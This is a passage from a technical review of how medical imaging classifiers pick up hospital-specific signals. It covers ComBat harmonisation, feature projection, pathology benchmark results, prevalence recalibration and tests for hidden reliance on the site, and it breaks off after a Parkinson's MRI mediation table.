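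Under preserved-site cross-validation, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation were no longer detectable. The AUC for ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, while results for tumour grade and other characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue changed little. With stain normalisation, 85% to 89% of the predictable characteristics still had a lower AUC, but it seemed to help, because the share that became undetectable dropped from 36% to between 18% and 27%. Howard and colleagues recommend it for that kind of benefit, but not to stop a network from learning the site.

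A lower AUC at unseen sites could mean only that the slides there look unfamiliar. The ancestry result has better support. The University of Chicago was the only site where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from Chicago wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without Chicago slides.

### ComBat: a shift and a scale for each site

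ComBat works on measurements, such as the thickness of a region of the brain's cortex or the features from a frozen network. Geneticists developed it to combine batches of gene-expression data. Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, describe its use on brain scans. For patient $i$ at site $s$, it models measurement $f$ as

$$m_{isf}=\alpha_f+\beta_f c_i+\gamma_{sf}+\delta_{sf}\,\varepsilon_{isf}.$$

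Here $\alpha_f$ is the overall average and $\varepsilon_{isf}$ is the patient's individual variation. The site adds a shift $\gamma_{sf}$ and multiplies the variation by a scale $\delta_{sf}$. The term $\beta_f c_i$ holds the effects of covariates, which are characteristics such as age or diagnosis that the developer wants to preserve. ComBat estimates all these quantities, removes the site's shift and scale, and puts the covariate effects back:

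$$m^*_{isf}=\frac{m_{isf}-\hat\alpha_f-\hat\beta_f c_i-\hat\gamma_{sf}}{\hat\delta_{sf}}+\hat\alpha_f+\hat\beta_f c_i.$$

A hospital with few scans gives unreliable estimates, so ComBat borrows information across measurements. For a site with $n_s$ scans, it replaces the estimated shift with

$$\gamma^*_{sf}=\frac{n_s\tau_s^2\,\hat\gamma_{sf}+\delta_{sf}^2\,\bar\gamma_s}{n_s\tau_s^2+\delta_{sf}^2},$$

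where $\bar\gamma_s$ is the site's average shift over all measurements and $\tau_s^2$ is how much its shifts vary between them. The fewer the scans, the closer each shift moves to the site's average. ComBat treats the scale in a similar way.

Bayer and colleagues warn that ComBat removes the effect of any site-linked covariate that the developer did not list. ComBat also assumes that a scanner affects all patients alike, and it corrects each measurement separately, so sites can still differ in how their measurements vary together. An extension, CovBat, also corrects these differences. In its first published test, the site was harder to identify from data corrected with CovBat than with ComBat.

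### What happens when the disease is commoner at one hospital

ComBat cannot independently determine whether two hospitals' averages differ because of their scanners or their patients. Suppose that in the running example the disease raises some measurement by 1 unit and A's scanner raises it by 0.2. If healthy patients at B average 0, the average across all patients is 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50 at A and 0.03 at B. A developer who leaves the diagnosis out of the covariates and aligns A with B will subtract the full 0.47 difference from A's measurements, though the scanner accounts for only 0.2 of it.

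| Group | Uncorrected | Corrected without the diagnosis | Corrected with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, A | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Healthy, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseased, A | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Diseased, B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Before the correction, A's patients looked 0.2 units sicker than B's patients with the same diagnosis. After it, they looked 0.27 units healthier, so the correction replaced the scanner's effect with a larger one in the opposite direction. This new error always equals the disease effect multiplied by the difference in prevalence. A site probe that compares the hospitals' overall averages would detect no difference, which is another reason to probe diseased and healthy images separately.

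When the diagnosis is a covariate, ComBat compares patients with the same diagnosis, so it can estimate the scanner's 0.2 correctly. This requires both diseased and healthy patients at enough of the sites to separate the effects of scanner and disease. Including the diagnosis also creates a problem when the finished model is used on a new patient, because the formula for $m^*$ contains that patient's covariates, including the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

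### How the diagnosis leaks into the test

Researchers can get round this in a study, where they already know every patient's diagnosis, but the test result then means little. Rearranging the formula shows where the diagnosis enters:

$$m^*_{isf}=\frac{m_{isf}-\hat\gamma_{sf}}{\hat\delta_{sf}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\hat\delta_{sf}}\Big)\big(\hat\alpha_f+\hat\beta_f c_i\big).$$

If a site's scale is 1.25, entering "diseased" instead of "healthy" changes the corrected measurement by a fifth of the disease effect, whatever the scan shows. Across hundreds of measurements, these changes can together strongly indicate which diagnosis was entered. If every site's scale is 1, the correction doesn't need the patient's diagnosis.

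A second leak occurs when researchers fit ComBat to the whole dataset before setting aside test cases. The test patients' measurements and diagnoses then influence the estimates of the disease effect and the site shifts. Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even a simple site correction that preserves group differences can make results look more certain than they are when the groups are unevenly spread across sites.

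Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect of these choices on two tasks. The first was detecting dementia or mild cognitive impairment in brain scans from two sites, one with 100 patients and 10 controls and the other with 10 patients and 100 controls. The second was using blood-gas measurements to predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis would die. Ten hospitals contributed almost only survivors, and another ten almost only patients who died. The researchers also ran both tasks with equal numbers of the two outcomes at every site. The table gives the AUCs.

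| Correction | Dementia, linked to site | Dementia, balanced | Sepsis, linked to site | Sepsis, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ComBat without the outcome | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| ComBat with the outcome, fitted on training data but using test outcomes | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ComBat with the outcome, fitted on all data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
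| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

ComBat without the outcome as a covariate did badly whenever outcome and site were linked. By the same arithmetic as above, removing each site's average in the dementia task would alone remove about two thirds of the average difference between patients and controls in any measurement. In a more extreme test, a model had to estimate age from data in which each of four sites supplied a different age group. After ComBat without age as a covariate, the model gave everyone roughly the average age, and its mean error rose from 6.2 to 15.9 years.

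No correction shows a benefit in the balanced columns. A developer who has already balanced prevalence may therefore gain little from ComBat, though Nieto and colleagues accept that results might differ on other data.

PrettYharmonize corrects for site differences without using the test set's outcomes. It corrects each new scan twice, once as if the patient were healthy and once as if diseased, and obtains a prediction from each version. A second model then combines the two predictions. In its developers' tests on simulated data, where only the site predicted the label, the method lowered accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%. The ideal was 50%.

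PrettYharmonize's results on the linked data are harder to interpret, because the test data had the same association between site and outcome as the training data. Ranking by site alone would give an AUC of about 0.91 in the dementia task and 0.97 in the sepsis task, so a method could improve its score by using the site more. PrettYharmonize may do this, because in the rearranged formula the difference between the two corrected versions of a scan depends on the site's scale and not on the scan, so the second model might infer the site from it. Testing on data with the association reversed would show whether it does.

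Developers have better ways to resolve the dilemma. Nieto and colleagues mention scanning the same volunteers, or a standard test object, at every site, so that any difference must come from the equipment. This is costly and has to be repeated when the equipment changes. A cheaper option is to estimate each site's shift and scale from its healthy patients only, then use those estimates to correct everyone's data. New patients' data can then be corrected without knowing their diagnosis, but the method works only if healthy patients are comparable across hospitals and the scanner affects diseased and healthy tissue alike.

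None of this helps at a hospital that supplied no data for the correction, because ComBat has no shift or scale for it. The neuroimaging website Brainder (2026) offers functions that fit ComBat on training data and apply it to test data, but notes that they can't work when the test data come from a site missing from the training data. A new hospital would first have to supply some scans. If it supplied them without diagnoses, ComBat would again treat any difference in prevalence as a scanner effect.

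### Deleting the directions that reveal the site

Null-space projection also corrects features, but it doesn't need to know which hospital a new image came from. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the iterative version to remove attributes such as gender from the numerical representations of text. For two hospitals, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the hospital from the features $h$. Its weights $w$ define a direction in feature space.
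2. Remove that direction from every image's features by replacing $h$ with $h-\dfrac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every image.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

One round of projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each contain part of the same information. With more than two hospitals, each round removes several directions. The developer saves the combined projection and applies it to every later image.

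Each round may also remove useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, for gender in word representations, a single projection based on the groups' averages hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the remaining features less. Both methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the site.

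Projection has the same difficulty with prevalence as ComBat. If the scanner moves an image's features by a vector $g$ and the disease moves them by $d$, the average features at A and B differ by

$$g+(\pi_A-\pi_B)\,d = g+0.27\,d.$$

Deleting this direction therefore also deletes part of the disease signal. Fitting the site classifier only on healthy patients would leave only $g$, under the same conditions as for ComBat. Even then, some disease signal could be lost, because a scanner and a disease can change the same features.

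### Rahbar's removal experiment

Rahbar (2026) found site information in raw brain scans and untrained networks, and also tried to remove it from the features of a frozen network. Iterative projection lowered the corrected site score at the last layer from 0.94 to 0.07, and ComBat lowered it to zero.

Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the site left out. Neither projection nor ComBat significantly improved classification of sex or autism diagnosis. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 with neither method, 0.626 with projection and 0.616 with ComBat. For autism, ComBat did better than projection, which Rahbar attributes to ComBat preserving differences related to diagnosis. If ComBat used the held-out patients' diagnoses, leakage could also explain the advantage.

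The lack of a gain is weak evidence about heavily confounded data. Autism was almost equally common at most ABIDE-I sites, so using the site would have done little to help a classifier predict diagnosis. The features also contained little information about diagnosis that removing site differences could reveal.

The damage was much clearer in segmentation, where a network outlines the parts of the brain. Rahbar attached a decoder, which turns features into outlines, to the frozen network and trained it on two sites. On held-out sites, the average overlap between its outlines and the reference outlines was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the results of removing directions from the features.

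| Removed | Overlap on held-out sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Site directions at the last of five stages | 0.84 |
| Site directions at all five stages | 0.18 |
| As many random directions | 0.83 |

The loss was greatest in small structures deep in the brain. Overlap fell from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus, compared with 0.83 to 0.65 for the cerebral cortex. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode the site also encode anatomy.

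Deleting random directions rules out the number of deleted directions as the cause, but site directions probably account for much more of the variation in the features, so deleting them changes the decoder's input more. A stricter control would delete other directions with equally large variation. Rahbar also removed the site directions after training the decoder, and a decoder trained on the corrected features might recover some of the lost performance. But the uncorrected decoder already worked well at new sites, so the correction severely harmed performance without fixing any visible problem.

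### Pathology foundation models and PathoROB

Site signatures can cause errors in pathology even when prevalence doesn't differ between sites. In early 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features. The analysis covered breast and colon cancer, each with the same number of slides from five centres. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the images responsible for a wrong label would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. With features from Phikon-v2, the share was over 95% among the closest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier relies on overall similarity, which depended mostly on the centre, even though the centre was no help in predicting the label in such balanced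 data.

The three researchers behind that study later helped develop PathoROB, a benchmark whose journal paper appeared in June 2026. It covers about 100,000 image patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that created it with the company Aignostics and others. For the 20 foundation models tested, classifiers could identify the centre from a model's features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

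PathoROB combines a robustness index, which measures whether similar features reflect biology or the centre, with measures of the effect on predictions. One of its datasets consists of 94 combinations of two classes and two centres from TCGA. With such two-by-two sets, researchers can vary the association between class and centre step by step, training one classifier on equal numbers of images from all four groups and others on data in which each class comes increasingly from one centre. They can then compare accuracy on the same balanced test images. Because the classes, centres and number of training images stay the same, any growing loss of accuracy comes from the association.

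All 20 models had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark released before the journal paper, gives their robustness scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and reports that models trained on more data tended to score higher. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a classifier classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

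The PathoROB researchers also tested corrections that leave the foundation model unchanged. BIFOLD reports that these can substantially reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of errors caused by the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* adds that performance still dropped across centres when the researchers combined stain normalisation of the images with batch correction of the features, such as ComBat. The reduction in risk is still better than Howard and colleagues' site scores might suggest, and it shows why a correction can be worth making even when the site remains decodable.

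Some developers have since returned to changing the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trained ten of them further and evaluated the results with PathoROB. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that the robustness index rose for every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Most ended up near 0.9, and their features still grouped images by biological class about as well as before. However, the index only measures which images have similar features, so a linear classifier trained on confounded data might still identify the centre from those features and use it.

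## Adjusting scores for each hospital's prevalence

Balancing, penalties and image corrections are all meant to prevent a model's predictions from depending on the hospital. A developer can instead let the model learn each hospital's prevalence, then remove that prevalence from the scores or replace it. The simplest version needs only a finished model's scores, so it also works with frozen foundation models and commercial software.

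### Replacing each hospital's prevalence with a common one

In log-odds, the ideal score for pooled data is the image evidence plus the hospital's prevalence term. Subtracting that term leaves the evidence, and adding a reference prevalence $\pi^*$ turns the result back into a probability. If $r$ is the original score and $\pi_s$ is the prevalence among the training images from site $s$, the corrected score $r^*$ is given by

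$$\operatorname{logit}(r^*)=\operatorname{logit}(r)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi_s)+\operatorname{logit}(\pi^*).$$

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same rule for adjusting a score from one prevalence to another. The derivation assumes that diseased patients' scores have the same distribution in both settings, and that healthy patients' scores do too.

Suppose the reference prevalence is 10% (odds of 0.111) and an image has a score of 0.5 (odds of 1). At Hospital A, dividing by the prevalence odds of 0.43 and multiplying by 0.111 gives odds of 0.26, or a score of about 0.21. At Hospital B, where the prevalence odds are 0.031, the result is 3.6, or about 0.78. The same original score is much stronger evidence of disease at B because it is much further above the prevalence there. A different reference prevalence would shift every log-odds by the same amount, changing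 the probabilities but not the ranking.

The formula assumes that the score contains the whole prevalence term. A network that ignored the hospital would give an uninformative image a score of 16.5% at both hospitals. The formula would change this to about 5% at A and 42% at B, which is a hospital effect as strong as the one it was meant to remove, but in the opposite direction. The developer therefore has to calibrate the scores at each hospital before applying the formula.

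*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) calibrates scores by adding one constant to every log-odds, chosen so that the average score in a labelled pilot sample equals that sample's prevalence. A constant can't correct scores that are too extreme in both directions, as those of neural networks often are. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) therefore rescales the network's raw outputs as well as shifting them, and weights the calibration data to match the prevalence expected in use.

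Godau and colleagues tested recalibration on 30 medical image classification tasks. Calibration stayed good even when one class was ten times as common as another, and there were 25% fewer wrong decisions on average than without recalibration. However, they created the new prevalences by dropping images from the same datasets, so the scanners never changed. Developers seem to use such corrections rarely. Of 53 papers that had used the same data, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

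### Averaging over the hospitals

Backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference, gives the classifier the hospital as an explicit input and then averages its effect away. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) credits Landeiro and Culotta with showing, in 2016, that it can make classifiers more robust. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the features of each image or text, together with a variable for its site.
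2. For a new patient, keep the features fixed and compute a prediction as if the patient had come from each site in turn.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each by the site's share of the training data.

$$P_{\text{adj}}(y=1\mid x)=\sum_s P(y=1\mid x,s)\,P(s)$$

In the running example, an image with a likelihood ratio of 5 would score 68% at A and 13% at B. The adjusted score is the average, 41%, at either hospital. If the classifier is ideal, this ranks patients in the same order as the subtraction formula, because both scores depend only on the likelihood ratio and increase with it. But averaging, unlike subtraction, does not require knowing which hospital a new patient comes from.

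The features also reveal the site, so the classifier can put part of the hospital's effect into the feature weights, where the averaging doesn't remove it. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, addressed this problem by coding the site as 10 instead of 1. Their logistic regression penalised squared weights. With the larger code, a site weight a tenth as big has the same effect at a hundredth of the penalty, so fitting the model tends to put the hospital's effect in the site weight.

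One study calls confounding by site in collections of clinical text "confounding by provenance." It used 2,528 notes about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 about intensive-care patients in the MIMIC collection from Boston. The task was to find notes that recorded drug abuse, which made up 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. The gap probably came from how the notes were sampled, not from the patients.

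They set the training prevalences at 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, then varied the ratio between the two in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the positive notes with fewer false alarms. As positive notes became relatively more common in MIMIC, the adjusted classifier eventually did better, by 0.02 to 0.04 when it used the presence of individual words. When the original association between hospital and label became even stronger, the adjusted classifier did worse by 0.01 to 0.02, because the unadjusted one could still use the source of the notes to improve its predictions.

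In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the same group tested features from two pretrained language models, measuring how steeply performance changed as the association between source and label changed. In one setting with Sentence-BERT, adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005, but it made little difference with Llama 2. An image classifier trained on frozen features could use the same procedure, but site signatures in scans are so easy to decode that the classifier might well keep using them.

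### Kina and Petersen's experiment

In September 2026, Kina and Petersen tested prevalence correction on chest X-rays. The shortcut was the chest drain, so they grouped images by whether a drain was present. They treat shortcut learning as calibration to each group's training prevalence, so their remedy is to calibrate all groups to the same prevalence.

Their post-hoc method leaves the trained network unchanged. It divides the validation images by group and uses beta calibration, a standard technique, to fit each group its own curve for converting scores to probabilities. It weights the images so that positives and negatives count equally within each group. The weighted fit does the calibration and the subtraction in one step, with a reference prevalence of 50%. The table gives the AUCs for ordinarily trained models before and after this adjustment.

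| Model and data | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen), CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen), CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

For the DenseNet on CheXpert, the correction brought the AUCs on both the aligned and misaligned sets to 0.73. Every pair in the aligned set consists of a positive image that shows a drain and a negative image that doesn't. The drain had made these pairs easier to rank correctly and those in the misaligned set harder. The AUC on the aligned set therefore fell because the correction removed the drain's effect, not because the model lost diagnostic ability.

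Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had kept diagnostic features and that its final classifier was the main problem. The evidence supports the first conclusion. Adjusting each group's scores with a rising curve adds no information about individual patients, so the information that ranks them at 0.73 was already in the original scores. That information might still include other shortcuts, such as the patient's position.

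After the correction, the two frozen foundation models had a misaligned AUC well above the aligned one. For MedImageInsight, the aligned AUC went from 0.26 above the misaligned AUC to 0.16 below it. This looks like overcorrection, although a pneumothorax may also be easier to see before a drain has begun to treat it. On SIIM-ACR, a second X-ray collection, the correction seems to have been too small.

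Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty on the difference in average score between images with and without a drain, calculated separately for positive and negative images. This is a weaker form of independence within each label because it matches only averages. With the DenseNet on CheXpert, the penalty did better than adversarial training but worse than post-hoc correction. With MedImageInsight, the version that averaged scores over the whole training set gave AUCs of 0.77 on aligned and 0.89 on misaligned cases, slightly better overall than the post-hoc method. Adding post-hoc correction to the penalties generally made CheXpert results slightly worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

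The test sets had only 100 images each, balanced across the four combinations of drain and disease. Each AUC therefore compares about 25 positive images with 25 negative ones, and by the usual formula an AUC of 0.73 is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. The ten repeated runs don't reduce this uncertainty, because they vary the training and not the test images. For CheXpert, the group labels came mostly from another network, which had an AUC of 0.84 at detecting drains. Hospital labels should be easier to get, since records normally show where a scan came from. But a hospital can affect the whole image rather than adding a single object to it as a drain does.

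### What the correction leaves alone

If the corrected score always rises with the original score within each hospital, the correction keeps that hospital's patients in the same order and cannot change the within-site AUC. It can improve only comparisons between patients from different hospitals. If the joint pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, once corrected, ranked cross-site pairs about as well as within-site pairs, its pooled AUC would fall from 0.931 to about 0.79. The lower figure would be a fairer measure of the network's performance, but the correction would not help either hospital distinguish its patients with pneumonia from those without.

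The correction also can't remove a prevalence term that varies within a hospital, as it does when the network identifies the site imperfectly. Subtracting the same amount from all of A's log-odds doesn't change the gap in scores between images that look typical of A and images that look more like B's. Separate corrections for each department and scanner would help if department and scanner explain the gap, but each correction needs its own diseased and healthy validation images, and a hospital like B has few diseased images to divide among the corrections.

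A network that relied heavily on the hospital during training may have learned little about the disease, and adjusting its scores can't fix that. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) suggests that feature quality may determine whether prevalence correction improves or lowers accuracy.

### When the prevalence belongs in the score

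If disease really is ten times as common at A as at B, a score that ignores this difference gives a poor estimate of a patient's risk. An uninformative image would get 10% at both hospitals under the common reference, when the true figures are 30% and 3%. For use at A and B, the developer can set $\pi^*$ to each hospital's current prevalence. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, notes that ignoring differences between centres harms calibration, and that larger differences do more harm.

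*Prediction models for clustered data* (Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of adjustment on predictions of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The 1,642 patients were treated by 19 anaesthetists, whose patients had different rates of the problem. Adding a separate baseline for each anaesthetist raised the overall AUC from 0.66 to 0.69, but the AUC among patients of the same anaesthetist was 0.63 without the baselines and 0.62 with them. The baselines improved calibration, and the average predicted risk for each anaesthetist's patients matched the observed rate almost exactly. These were the same patients used to fit the baselines, so the match would probably be less exact for new patients.

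Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue more broadly that a model should adapt to such associations instead of ignoring them. Their classifier predicts the label and the group together, so two hospitals and a yes-or-no diagnosis would give four possible combinations. To adapt it to new images without needing their diagnoses, they start with how often each combination occurred in training and use those frequencies to calculate each new image's probabilities. They then average the probabilities across the new images to get new frequencies, and repeat the calculation until the frequencies stop changing.

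They tested this on fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with sex as the group. As the association between sex and disease changed, the adapted model generally had a higher AUC than models trained to ignore sex, but it had no advantage when the association disappeared. Sex could be predicted from the features with an AUC of 0.973, so adaptation must have acted mainly on comparisons between men and women. With hospitals as groups, the equivalent gain would come mainly from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Calibration is a better reason than this gain to include a prevalence term for each hospital.

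### Changing prevalence and new hospitals

Prevalence can change with the season, a new referral policy or an outbreak. If it fell from 30% to 10% at hospital A, the old model would still assign a 30% risk to an uninformative image, and a score of 0.5 would correspond to a true risk of about 21%. The correction formula can update the score if someone notices the change. Sun and colleagues' method could estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled scans, but it assumes that patients with the same disease status at the same hospital still produce the same kinds of image, which is no longer true after a change of scanner.

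*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) found that comparing the model's outputs over time reliably detects a change in prevalence but is not enough to detect a change in how the images are made. It presents a method that tells the two changes apart, and detects when both have happened, in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

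A new hospital is harder to adjust for because the correction has no setting for it. The network still adds a prevalence term to Hospital C's scores, which depends on whether C's images look more like A's or B's. For an uninformative image, the prevalence built into the score could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The developer needs to know both C's true prevalence and what to subtract. A labelled pilot sample can solve this problem, but it has to be large. At a prevalence of 3%, 200 patients would include about six cases, and the estimated prevalence could then range from about 1% to 6%.

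This is a good reason to leave the hospital out of a model meant for general use. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict antibiotic resistance from health records at four American medical centres. They included the hospital as an input in one development version for comparison, but left it out of the pooled models they released.

### Counting the prevalence twice

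Doctors usually know whether a disease is common at their hospital. If the score already includes that information, they may count it again. Suppose a doctor at B sees a score of 13% and assumes it describes an average patient in the training pool, where the prevalence was 16.5%. Adjusting for B's lower prevalence would reduce the estimate to about 2%, although 13% was right for B. A doctor at A who made the same mistake would raise a correct 68% to 82%.

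Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, simulated a doctor who combines a network's score with patient characteristics and hospital procedures, unaware that the score already reflects them. The network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78, but only 0.52 on test images matched for those variables, so most of its apparent skill came from them. Combining the score with the variables as if they were independent evidence gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

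The loss in AUC was small, but AUC measures only ranking. Double counting can leave the ranking within a hospital unchanged while making every probability wrong, as in the example of A and B. To prevent double counting, the software can show either the corrected score with its reference prevalence, or the local risk with a note that it already includes the hospital's prevalence.

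## Testing whether reliance on the hospital is gone or only hidden

After applying a remedy, a developer needs to know whether the hospital where an image was taken still affects the patient's disease score when the evidence of disease stays the same. Several tests can help, but each can miss a fault that another would detect. A simple model with a known fault shows how the tests differ.

### A model that adds two to every score from Hospital A

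Suppose a model measures disease evidence on a scale where healthy patients average 0 and diseased patients average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. It then adds 2 to the score of every image from Hospital A. This offset is realistic, because one unit on this scale adds one to the log-odds of disease, and an ideal predictor for the running example would add about 2.6.

The chance that a diseased image outscores a healthy one is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their average scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two patients from the same hospital, the offset cancels, so $\Delta=1$ and the chance is 76%. A diseased patient from hospital A outscores a healthy one from hospital B 98% of the time ($\Delta=3$), but a diseased patient from B outscores a healthy one from A only 24% of the time ($\Delta=-1$).

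The AUC of any test set is a weighted average of these figures. With the pair shares of the running example, it is

$$0.434\times0.76+0.528\times0.98+0.038\times0.24\approx0.86.$$

In a balanced pool, where the hospitals have equal size and prevalence, each of the four kinds of pair makes up a quarter and the AUC is 0.69. In an inverted pool, with prevalences of 3% at A and 30% at B, the AUC is 0.49. The table compares this model with one that has no offset and one that has the offset but measures disease evidence half as well.

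| Model | Confounded pool | Balanced pool | Inverted pool | Any single hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Offset of 2 at A | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Offset of 2 at A, half the disease evidence | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

If the second model is used at an outside hospital, C, whose images all look like A's, every score is 2 too high, but the AUC is still 0.76, the same as for the model without the fault. The decision threshold, however, does not carry over from B to C. A cut-off of 1.28 flags 10% of healthy patients and 39% of diseased ones at B, but 76% of healthy patients at C. The opposite error is just as serious. A cut-off that flags 10% of healthy patients at A would catch only about 1% of diseased patients at a hospital whose images look like B's.

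The third model has a different problem, which does show up in an outside AUC. A network that can lower its training loss by recognising the hospital may learn less about the disease and so rank patients poorly everywhere. The COVIDx model from the early pandemic fits this pattern, with a perfect internal AUC and poor results everywhere else. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues measured a drop after adding outside cancers to a breast-screening dataset. This may be a milder case, though reliance on the source is only one possible cause.

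The third model also scores higher than the first on the confounded pool, 0.79 to 0.76, even though it is worse at every hospital. A developer who chose between them by the pooled score would therefore pick the worse model.

### What a site probe can miss

A developer who uses a site probe to judge a remedy can make two opposite mistakes.

The first mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the hospital no longer matters. Suppose one feature is always 0 at B, and is +1 or −1 equally often at A. Its average is the same at both hospitals, so a logistic regression gives it no weight and does no better than guessing. But a later layer of the disease network could square the feature, which gives 1 at A and 0 at B, and use the result to add 2 to every score from A. The choice of images can also hide a difference between hospitals. In the earlier ComBat example, a correction made the two hospitals'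 overall averages equal but left A's patients 0.27 units below B's patients with the same diagnosis.

The probe should be a newly trained classifier, because adversarial training has taught the network to fool the classifier used during training. It should be run separately on diseased and healthy images, in both linear and nonlinear versions. The most direct version uses only the disease score. In the example above, a randomly chosen healthy image from hospital A scores higher than one from hospital B 92% of the time, so the score alone predicts the hospital.

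A remedy can also make the probe fail by destroying useful information. Luu and Tuchinov applied LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute, to features of brain scans from 17 public datasets. Across the seven neural networks they tested, LEACE cut the balanced accuracy of dataset identification from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26. It also lowered the balanced accuracy of identifying the MRI sequence by 0.14 to 0.24, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

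They tried three other removal methods as well, including adversarial training. None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved recognition of the sequence in an unseen dataset, and seven significantly worsened it. The experiment shows that the site score can fall while useful information is lost and performance at new sites doesn't improve. It doesn't show how removal would affect a diagnostic shortcut, because the label was the scanner setting and not a disease.

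The opposite mistake is to reject a sound model because the hospital can still be predicted from its features. The disease classifier may give those features no weight, and Rahbar found that site probes score highly even on untrained networks.

A test that looks only at a model's features can show at most that they contain information about the site. Requiring several such tests to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 12 shortcut detectors on artificial features. Three reported a shortcut every time, even when the researchers had put none in, and four never reported one. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms.

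A developer can easily check any test in this section for false alarms by shuffling the hospital codes among the diseased images and, separately, among the healthy ones, then running the test again. Shuffling keeps each hospital's disease prevalence but breaks the link between code and image, so a test that still detects a site signature is faulty.

### Is a Parkinson's classifier a hidden site classifier?

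In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* (2024), Souza, Winder and colleagues tried to go beyond showing that site information is present and test whether a network uses it. Using 1,880 brain scans from 41 centres, they built a network that correctly classified 74% of test scans as coming from people with Parkinson's disease or healthy people. They then froze the network, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict the centre or scanner type from the same features. It identified the right centre for 71% of scans and the right scanner type, out of 19, for 79%.

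It also identified the person's sex correctly 75% of the time, but answering "male" for everyone would have been right 65% of the time. It was right for 92% of men and 45% of women.

The researchers then checked whether centre, scanner or sex could serve as a shortcut. The share of people with Parkinson's differed significantly between centres and between scanners, but not between the sexes. They therefore ran a mediation analysis for centre and scanner. This analysis splits the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not. The third variable was the centre or scanner that the retrained layer predicted.

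| Third variable | Association passing through it | Remaining association |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed centre | 1.499 | 1.490 |
| Guessed scanner | 0.728 | 2.003 |

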